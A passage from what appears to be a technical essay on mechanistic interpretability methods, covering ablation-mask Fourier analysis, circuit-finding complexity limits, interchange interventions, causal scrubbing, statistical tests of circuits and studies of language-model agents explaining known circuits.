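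Fourier analysis makes such comparisons systematic. Let s_i be 1 if component i is intact and −1 if the experiment ablates it. Any score that depends on the mask can then be expressed as a sum of products:

f(s) = c_0 + Σ c_i s_i + Σ c_ij s_i s_j + …

with further terms for larger groups. The two toy cases become

A or B: f = ¾ + ¼ s_A + ¼ s_B − ¼ s_A s_B

A and B: f = ¼ + ¼ s_A + ¼ s_B + ¼ s_A s_B

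The last term has opposite signs in the two cases, so its sign distinguishes them. In the "or" case, A and B also have non-zero terms of their own, even though ablating either one alone in the intact model has no effect. Half of the masks remove B, and in those runs the answer depends on whether A is present. The same is true with A and B swapped.

Each coefficient is the average, over random masks, of the score multiplied by the corresponding product, so the same runs can be used to estimate all of them. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,700 random masks are enough for 95% confidence that the estimates for all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs are within 0.125 of their true values. That is accurate enough to distinguish a coefficient of ¼ from zero. An "or" of three components has coefficients of ⅛. Detecting these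 among all the triples takes about 8,600 masks, whereas ablating each triple separately would take 487,344 runs.

When only a few coefficients are large, a more careful choice of masks can also recover bigger combinations. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) do this in *SPEX*, which uses a sparse Fourier transform. The basic idea works as follows:

1. The researcher runs a structured family of masks, such as 256 masks that vary in only eight independent ways. These runs cannot separate all the coefficients, so the transform adds them together in 256 totals. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
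2. The researcher repeats the family with a chosen group of components switched, so that each mask ablates those it had left intact and leaves intact those it had ablated. A coefficient changes sign if its combination includes an odd number of the switched components.
3. Each repetition therefore answers one yes/no question about the combination behind each total. The switched groups come from an error-correcting code, so the answers together identify the combination, much as binary digits identify a single component.
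4. If a total contains two large coefficients, the program subtracts one that it has already identified from another family and solves for the other.

The design runs three families of 256 masks and repeats each one 40 times, for a total of 31,488 runs. For 144 heads, 40 yes/no answers are enough to identify any of the roughly 499 million combinations of up to five heads. No mask depends on an earlier result, so all the runs can go in one round, although the decoding proceeds step by step. The number of runs grows with the number of large coefficients and the size of the combinations, but only logarithmically with the number of components.

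SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs for problems with up to about a thousand parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits a series of small decision trees that predict the output from the mask, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. This relies on the observation that when a large combination matters, some smaller combinations within it usually matter too. The main tests of both methods masked parts of the input, such as words. In these tests, *ProxySPEX* reproduced the model's output about 20% more accurately than methods that give each part only a separate effect. Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads on a question-answering task and found interactions within and between layers.

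As with the binary-digit groups, the main doubt is whether the network still works with half of its heads missing. If it does not, the results contain no information about backups. Masks that ablate fewer heads avoid this problem, but they rarely remove all three name movers together. If each mask ablates 14 of the 144 heads, this happens in only about one experiment in 1,300, so obtaining 250 such cases would take about 335,000 experiments. The follow-up by Gong and colleagues instead removes the name movers deliberately. So when a backup responds only to the loss of several particular components, and the network works only when few components are ablated at once, a second round greatly reduces the number of experiments needed.

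### Limits that no order of experiments removes

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computing it takes to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, some of them even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Under standard assumptions in computer science, this means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even for algorithms that have a complete description of the network and can simulate any intervention in any order. The proofs therefore also rule out a sequential strategy that always finds the circuit in a modest number of quick steps. The results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier.

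Weaker goals are achievable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares several definitions of a "minimal" circuit. The weakest, taken from Adolfi and colleagues, requires a working circuit to contain at least one component whose removal would break it. Binary search finds such a circuit, and the number of tests grows logarithmically with the number of components, to about eight for 144 heads. A stricter definition requires that removing any single component would break the circuit. Repeated sweeps through the components find a circuit that meets this definition, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components.

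Even the stricter version can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1.

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. In the circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3, removing any one part makes the output wrong for some input, so each seems necessary. But removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves the output correct.

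The example also has more than one correct circuit. Part 1 alone gives the right output, and so does either of parts 2 and 3 combined with either of parts 4 and 5. That makes five circuits that work and would fail if any part were removed. A researcher could test all 64 subsets of the six parts, in any order, and would still have five. Choosing the smallest would leave only part 1, but the researcher would have to supply that preference because the experiments don't.

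Larger models also have several circuits for one behaviour, such as the interchangeable ones Makou and colleagues found for the copying task. They saw the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found that the circuits also differed in function. They also cite Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation of some toy models and found that several met the field's usual criteria at once.

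Proving that a component is unnecessary is also difficult. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, analyses the related problem of whether one of a system's inputs can be left out without changing any decision. A single counterexample shows that the input is needed, but showing that it can be left out requires ruling out every possible counterexample. Simas proves that the problem is coNP-complete when a compact logical circuit describes the system, so probably no method is fast in every case.

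Simas examines a classifier that reads images of digits as 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 test images, but reproducing them on all 4.3 billion possible images required 15. Simas could establish this without running every image because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the possible images into a manageable number of cases. No such method exists for transformers at present, and a head that has no effect on 500 prompts, alone or in combination, may still matter on other prompts.

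## Forming and testing an explanation of what a component does

An ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same ablation result may fit several accounts of the component's role. A researcher can list a model's components from its code but has no such list of the roles a component might play.

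Suppose a head raises the logit of "Mary" when it attends to "Mary". It might copy people's names, capitalised words or any word at all. The table shows which words the head should copy under each explanation.

| Word the head attends to | Copies people's names | Copies capitalised words | Copies any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris | no | yes | yes |
| mary | yes | no | yes |
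| table | no | no | yes |

All three explanations would pass a test that uses only capitalised names, however many names it includes. Testing both "Paris" and "mary" would distinguish them, but a researcher who has thought only of name copying has no reason to try either.

### The argument for sequence

The case for sequential experiments on role questions has four premises:

1. A claim about a component's role covers inputs without any practical limit.
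2. No battery that anyone could run covers them all.
3. The most informative inputs are those on which rival explanations disagree.
4. Earlier results suggest the rivals.

If all four hold, the listing claim is true of role questions, because researchers will think of some informative experiments only partway through an investigation.

Each premise is open to objection. To begin with, a researcher can make a narrower claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, asks researchers to state which inputs they want to explain, which causal questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

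L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between the two answers. "Head 9.9 copies names in sentences from these 15 templates" is a claim of this limited kind. It also says little about other text. On the name task alone, for example, the copy-suppression head 10.7 would seem to suppress only names.

A battery of tests also doesn't have to include every input to support a claim about all of them. If 299 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on fewer than 1% of prompts of that kind. Sampling can still miss rare failures, and a rival explanation may differ from the favoured one only on rare prompts. For some small networks, a mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs without running the network on them.

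Random prompts can also separate rival explanations, without anyone searching for cases where they disagree. If two explanations disagree on one prompt in ten, 29 random prompts have a 95% chance of including such a case. If they disagree on one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 prompts. Interventions can also separate them. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to use a component's proposed role to predict where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. A battery can record many of these quantities in every run, in case they become useful later.

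The best objection to the fourth premise is that a language model can list many rival explanations, and tests to distinguish them, before anyone runs an experiment. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes top-down research that starts by listing the algorithms a network might be using. Fifty explanations form 1,225 pairs. If each pair needs one 2-second test, eight copies of the model could run all the tests in about five minutes.

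A short list of possible explanations may need very few tests. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which activity on both sides of one brain area predicts which movement a waiting mouse will make. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two sides might hold spare copies of it, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the end of the wait. This suggested that either side could maintain the activity and restore it in the other. A researcher who had listed these three possibilities could have planned both tests at the start.

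The list helps only if it includes the right explanation or something close to it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that the researchers had to work out which hypotheses to test, and that testing the wrong ones could make them miss causal structure that was there. But if the results fit none of the fifty explanations, the researcher knows to write another list and run a second round. The argument therefore supports a few rounds with large batches at least as well as a long chain of single experiments. The number of rounds a question needs depends mostly on how much the researcher already knows.

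### A microprocessor with every transistor tested

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, an early home-computer processor that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and chose the start-up of three video games as the behaviours to study: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

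In one experiment from "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. They call this removing the transistor, but their simulation forced its input high, which left it permanently on.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
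| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the argument. More than half of the transistors mattered for at least one game, and 186 mattered for exactly one. The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of the circuits that add numbers, but the results did not reveal those functions. A reader who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some transistors specialise in Donkey Kong, which Jonas and Kording call grossly misleading.

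A stricter standard from neuroscience, the double dissociation, would not have prevented the mistake. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that researchers trust it more than a single dissociation. In a double dissociation, damage to region A impairs function X but not Y, while damage to region B impairs Y but not X. If disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the two would meet this standard, even though neither performs a function specific to a game.

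Jonas and Kording had already tested every transistor on every game, so more experiments of the same kind could not have helped. The three yes/no results for each transistor, one per game, can sort transistors into at most eight groups, whatever the order of the tests. A useful follow-up would have had to change the program, the measured outcome or the part of the chip they disabled.

Jonas and Kording mention similar improvements. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been running code that used one operation at a time, and they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Someone who knew the chip's instructions could write a short program for each one, then disable each transistor under each program in a single round of experiments. So the study mainly lacked suitable tasks and variables. Follow-up experiments might have led someone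 without this knowledge to the idea of an adder, but Jonas and Kording are cautious about that route. They write that people may guess a model of a simple system and improve it by trying to falsify it, but that this process may never converge for a system that isn't simple.

Recording more activity didn't solve the problem either. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity strongly followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly related to that brightness.

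### Swapping a value instead of removing it

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim than an ablation does. The researcher first writes down a candidate causal model, which is a simple program with named intermediate values, and says which part of the network holds each value. The test is a form of activation patching, which copies the chosen part's activity from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The researcher can predict the network's output by making the same replacement in the program.

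Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 6, 9), which sums to 19. The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activity at one location with the activity from the source run. The table gives the output predicted under each of several claims about what that location holds.

| Value held at the location | Predicted answer after the swap |
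|---|---|
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| x + y + z | 19 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 6 |

In the first four cases, an ablation might show only that the answer changes. The swap gives a different answer in each, so a single run can be enough to reject four of the five claims. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction.

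*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory behind these tests, treats ablation as a special case in which the candidate model has an input, an output and one intermediate variable with two possible values. Such a model can represent whether the part matters, but not what information it holds. The journal version by Geiger (2025) also describes activation patching, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders in the same terms.

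A researcher can run an interchange intervention at a single known location before stating a candidate model, because the swap requires only two inputs and a place to copy activity from. They could swap the output of each head between thousands of pairs of prompts, store the results, and later test candidate models by comparing their predictions with those results.

Having a hypothesis also helps the researcher choose useful pairs of inputs. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the claims y + z and x + z both predict 15, so this swap cannot distinguish them. Randomly chosen numbers rarely cause this problem, but useful pairs of sentences are harder to find. To test whether a head records which name came first, a researcher needs prompts that change the order of the names and little else. A set of prompts written without that hypothesis in mind may contain no such pair.

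*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding questions can only narrow the set of explanations that answer them all perfectly. It adds that when a network has spare pathways that operate only in some contexts, researchers don't know beforehand which kind of intervention will distinguish the explanations. It suggests choosing the questions that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is a sequential design.

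### Finding a value spread across many neurons

A network may store a value in a combination of neurons that each also contribute to other values. Suppose two neurons, a and b, store one value as a + b and another as a − b. On the base input a is 3 and b is 1, so the values are 4 and 2. On the source input both neurons are 5, so the values are 10 and 0. To change only the first value from 4 to 10, the researcher must set a to 6 and b to 4. Copying either neuron from the source would change both values.

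Distributed alignment search looks for the right combination automatically. It multiplies the activity h by a rotation matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates of the result, and rotates back:

h_new = Rᵀ [ m ⊙ R h_source + (1 − m) ⊙ R h_base ]

Here m is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the candidate model's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen.

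This search needs the candidate model from the start, because the model's predictions are the targets for training R. A different candidate would give a different rotation and therefore different swaps. Like Edge Pruning, the search is sequential only in that a formula determines each step from the last. A researcher with ten candidates can still run ten searches in parallel, because no search depends on another's result.

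The search may also find a good match for a false candidate. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues found that methods of this family can produce explanations even for networks with random weights. Makelov and colleagues found that swapping a combination of neurons can work by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. A high score is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom in how it matches variables to activity. Researchers can measure how much of the score comes from that freedom by running the same search on a randomised network, and they can plan this control at the outset.

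### Settling the variables with a feature dictionary

Instead of proposing variables one at a time, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder to supply thousands of them. This small network learns to rewrite each activity vector h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction that represents feature i, and f_i is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Afterwards the dictionary is fixed, so a program can ablate or swap every feature on every prompt without asking what any of them means.

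This removes part of the case for sequential experiments, since the researcher no longer has to guess which combinations of neurons to test. But it does not identify the right variables with certainty. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these features are not the only way to divide a model's activity. Individual features may also change from one training run to another, even when the larger spaces they cover remain much the same. In the adding network, one dictionary might contain a single feature for x + y, and another might have separate features for "the sum is 7" and "the sum is 8". A battery of single-feature ablations would then give a different picture of the same computation for each dictionary.

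Features may also be too broad. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that intervening on one feature often affects several behaviours, which leaves its role unclear. The dictionary also leaves out whatever the reconstruction fails to capture, so experiments on its features cannot test that part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more modest position, in which researchers use features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

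Jonas and Kording tried something similar on the microprocessor. They reduced the recorded activity of all its transistors to six underlying signals, choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of these signals closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real variables, but they revealed little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording had recorded only the start-up of a few games, so the six signals could not reflect any operation that start-up did not use. A feature dictionary has the same weakness if its training text contains few examples of the behaviour being studied.

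### Replacing everything that should not matter

Once a researcher has a complete explanation, a rule can determine the experiments to test it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes one such rule. The researcher draws the proposed explanation as a graph and matches each of its steps to a part of the network. If the explanation is correct, any change that it implies is irrelevant should leave the model's performance intact, so the method makes as many of these changes as possible at once.

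In Redwood Research's example, a model reads three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D checks whether either answer is yes. Neither the third number nor component C should matter.

The program tests this on the input (5, 6, 7) by working backwards from the output. It can replace A's activity with A's activity on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs. It can replace C's activity with C's activity on any input. The program then applies the same rule to whatever feeds into A, choosing new inputs at each step. If the explanation is right, the output should be about as accurate as before, even though the activity now comes from many different inputs.

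Redwood Research tested a three-part explanation of a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first part identified three heads that send the important information to the output. The second described where two of those heads get it, and the third did the same for the remaining head. The score was scaled so that 100% meant the model's normal performance and 0% meant its performance with shuffled answers. The first and second parts together scored 88%, the first and third scored 84%, and all three scored 72%. A more detailed explanation allows more replacements, so its errors have more chances to lower the score. The test of the full explanation combined activity from up to 51 inputs in one run.

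Once an explanation is stated, the method scores it by a fixed rule that requires no judgement, but researchers can then revise the explanation and test it again. Redwood Research made sequential revisions of this kind to its explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that has appeared before. A simple first version recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added information that the first version had left out, and treated three earlier heads separately. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

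Causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. If all the names in a dataset begin with capital letters and no other words do, a name detector and a capital-letter detector allow exactly the same replacements. An incomplete explanation can also score too well, for instance if it leaves out heads that normally work against the behaviour. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whatever details to the explanation change the score most, which would make the testing stage sequential too. A co-author of the method later called it by far the most reasonable measure available, but added that its negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research.

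### Statistical tests and formal guarantees

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. None of the tests searches through possible circuits, so a researcher can fix the whole procedure before running it.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Shi and colleagues set the tolerance so that the circuit should do better on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.

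The minimality test is meant to detect unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added connections and record how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to learn how much removing an irrelevant connection usually changes the score, then compare the effect of removing each of the circuit's own connections with that range. Because they test many connections, they divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction).

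| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they were not arbitrary. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

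The result of a fixed test also depends on how the test runs the circuit. In their 2026 study of copying circuits, Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the connections the search selected, with a common looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, also recommends applying the same method to networks with randomised weights, which contain no relevant mechanism, and comparing the results. If the real network scores higher than all 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

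Formal guarantees are stronger because they do not rely on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and give both the same input. They then use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. A second version of the proof covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could take over such a region, so the guarantee does not depend on which replacement values the researcher chooses.

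Hadad and colleagues report that circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the full model after tiny changes to the input, while their own circuits came with a proof that they behave like the network within chosen regions. The proof does not extend beyond those regions or show what any component computes. They used vision models that are common in tests of verification programs and much smaller than current language models.

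### Explanations that fit by chance

A researcher who keeps revising an explanation until it fits the data may be fitting accidents of the sample. Suppose an explanation predicts, for each of 20 prompts, whether ablating a head will change the model's answer. A worthless explanation is right half the time, and has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 predictions right. If a researcher tries 100 worthless explanations on the same prompts and their predictions are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. On 20 fresh prompts, an explanation that passed this way would average about ten correct predictions.

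*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal signals were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive, but only without a correction for the number of tests.

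A fixed battery can lead to the same error if the researcher compares many explanations with its results. But the correction is simple if the researcher also lists the explanations beforehand. For 100 explanations, the Bonferroni method requires a result that would occur by chance less than 0.05% of the time, which in the example means at least 18 correct predictions out of 20.

Sequential choice makes the number of comparisons harder to count, because different results would have led the researcher to different explanations. If ten yes/no results guide the revisions, there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 possible final explanations. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the accuracy of one explanation to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 prompts if the researcher stated the explanation beforehand. Allowing for all 1,024 explanations raises this to about 530. In practice, nobody can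 calculate the correction for a person who browses attention patterns and individual prompts, because that person reacts to far more than ten yes/no results.

Testing on fresh prompts avoids the need to calculate it. The researcher can explore one set of prompts in any way, write down the final explanation and the test, and then run that test once on another set. A set of 185 is still enough, however many explanations the researcher tried first. A program can easily generate new prompts from a template. If the explanation fails, testing a revised version requires another fresh set or a correction for the extra attempt.

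*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an agent to write down the expected result before it runs a causal test, and to start again with a new hypothesis if the test refutes the old one. But if each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing its test, an agent that tries ten of them has about a 40% chance of accepting one. A final test on unused prompts would catch most of these mistakes.

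New prompts from the old template protect against chance patterns in the first sample, but they share the template's limits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a proposed mechanism should predict observations beyond those used to construct it and identify when the regularity fails. For the head that seems to copy names, the confirming set should therefore include place names, lower-case names and ordinary nouns, because even a thousand new sentences about Mary and John would not distinguish between the three explanations.

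## Experiments comparing agents with systems given fixed results

Agents have been running interpretability experiments for a few years. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, tested how well a system could describe an unknown function in words. MAIA, an agent from 2024, generated and edited images to find out what neurons in vision models respond to. Haklay and colleagues credit MAIA's developers with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses. Their own study, from March 2026, comes closest to directly testing whether agents that work this way produce better explanations.

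### The same model with and without follow-up experiments

Haklay and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component does in circuits that other researchers had found. In one version, the agent could request experiments, read the results and request more. In the other, a one-shot system received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

Both versions relied on attention weights, activation patching and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activity partway through the network to show which words score highest at that point.

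| | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and logit lens | ten prompts at the start, then whatever it requests | ten prompts |
| Activation patching | whatever it requests | ten replacement prompts drawn at random |
| New prompts | can write its own | none |
| Rounds of reading results | 4.5 on average | 1 |

The circuits came from published analyses of six tasks.

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
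|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Contents of a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A second language model, GPT-5, compared each explanation with the roles that the original researchers had described for that circuit and picked the closest. The explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the component's published role. Claude also grouped components with similar functions, and Haklay and colleagues compared these groups with the published ones.

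The agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. It did about as well as the one-shot system, and neither consistently matched the human analyses. The scoring is like a multiple-choice exam, so a judge that picked roles at random would be right half the time on the later-year task and 29% of the time on average across the six tasks.

### Why the scores might be close

Claude had already memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the name circuit without giving it any results, it listed the name mover heads, the S-inhibition heads and several other groups by layer and number. Its outputs during the analyses never mentioned recognising the task. Most of its explanations did not use the original terminology, although the one-shot system once called head 9.9 a "name mover". GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit.

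Other roles were easy to guess. For the box task, where prompts list which object is in which box and then ask about one of them, Claude could propose an algorithm similar to the published one without any experiments. If both systems can guess an answer, the difference in their evidence is unlikely to affect the score.

The two systems also began with much the same evidence, and ten prompts may be enough to recognise a head that always attends to the previous word. The agent had to request any patching, while the one-shot system was given patching results from randomly drawn prompts. Such prompts can differ from the original in several ways at once, so the one-shot system might have done better with a better-designed fixed battery.

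The scoring also gave the agent no credit for testing its explanations more widely. On the name task, the agent wrote prompts to check whether a head works with verbs other than giving, with two people who both act, or with companies instead of people. Tests like these separate rival explanations of a head's role. But the judge compared only the final explanation with a published description, which the original researchers had based on a narrow set of prompts.

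Some published descriptions may be wrong, so an agent could lose a point for an accurate report. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

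Most of these problems make the two scores more similar, so the tie is weak evidence that follow-up experiments add nothing. However, the agent also had advantages unrelated to sequence, including more results and more opportunities to reason about them, and it still did not score higher. This suggests that ten prompts and a standard set of measurements were enough for the level of detail this scoring could detect.

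### Adding noise to the results

To find out whether Claude was using the results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the name task. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

With α = 0 the results are intact, and with α = 1 they are fully shuffled. If Claude relied only on memory, its accuracy should barely change as α rises. Accuracy hardly fell below α = 0.7, but both systems lost a lot of accuracy above that level, so they were using the evidence.

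This could mean that memory filled the gaps, or that the results were still readable. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the right name and divides the rest equally among 13 other words, and the shuffling differs between prompts. With α = 0.7, the right name still gets 0.23 on average and each other word gets 0.06, a difference that ten prompts would usually reveal. With α = 0.9, the averages are 0.12 and 0.07, close enough for chance to hide the difference.

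The test therefore makes pure recall an unlikely explanation for the tie, at least on this task. However, the noise affected both the ten starting prompts and the agent's later experiments, so the test does not show how much each contributed. Corrupting only the later results would separate the two. If the agent's accuracy stayed the same, the later experiments could not have contributed much.

### Judging groups of heads by swapping them

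Haklay and colleagues also measured how similar two heads are by exchanging their weights, which requires neither a judge nor a published description. If two heads do the same job, the exchange should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately the weights that determine what it copies, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed over 40 examples. They defined the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

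A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score of a head is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the averages for the five tasks that Haklay and colleagues scored this way.

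| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better on two tasks and the one-shot system on three. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same system. On every task, both systems beat random grouping, and the published groups did at least as well as either system's average.

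This second tie doesn't depend on ambiguous published descriptions, but memory could still affect it, because a system that had memorized the published groups would score well. The measure also checks only which heads belong together, so a system could group the name movers correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

### An agent tested on circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) reduces the memory problem by using small transformers with known circuits. The designers compiled these transformers from short programs, then retrained them to make their weights look more natural while preserving each component's function. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. It leaves out the name task because a language model might remember the answer.

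The paper's agent, HyVE, explains one component at a time. It records the component's activity, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. An ambiguous result counts as a refutation, and HyVE may try at most three hypotheses.

One of the programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. HyVE found that the first MLP layer's output for x differed from its output for other letters by about 2.65, while the outputs for the other letters differed from one another by less than 0.1. It guessed that the layer detects x and tested this by replacing the layer's output for an x with its output for another letter, and vice versa. The model's answer changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, so HyVE kept the hypothesis.

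The table compares four language models running HyVE. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the descriptions of components and tasks, including their own, and the lower of the two scores counted. People rated the test plans for a sample of 17 components.

| Model | Role category correct | Description score (0–1) | Task identified | Code ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
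| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role categories are fairly easy to guess because there are only five and each belongs to one type of component. Labeling every MLP layer a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator", without running any experiments, would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). The description scores are more informative, and they are well below the maximum.

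The three commercial models rarely proposed hypotheses that their observations did not support, but they had more trouble testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, and it left more components unresolved than the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a hypothesis most often, which may be partly because its tests were less sound than GPT-5.4's. A false hypothesis is more likely to pass a test that doesn't address its main claim.

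HyVE needs two rounds for a component even when it accepts its first hypothesis, one to observe the component and one to test the hypothesis. Each rejected hypothesis adds at least one more round. The number of components for which HyVE accepted its first hypothesis therefore indicates how often it judged two rounds to be enough, though that judgement could be wrong.

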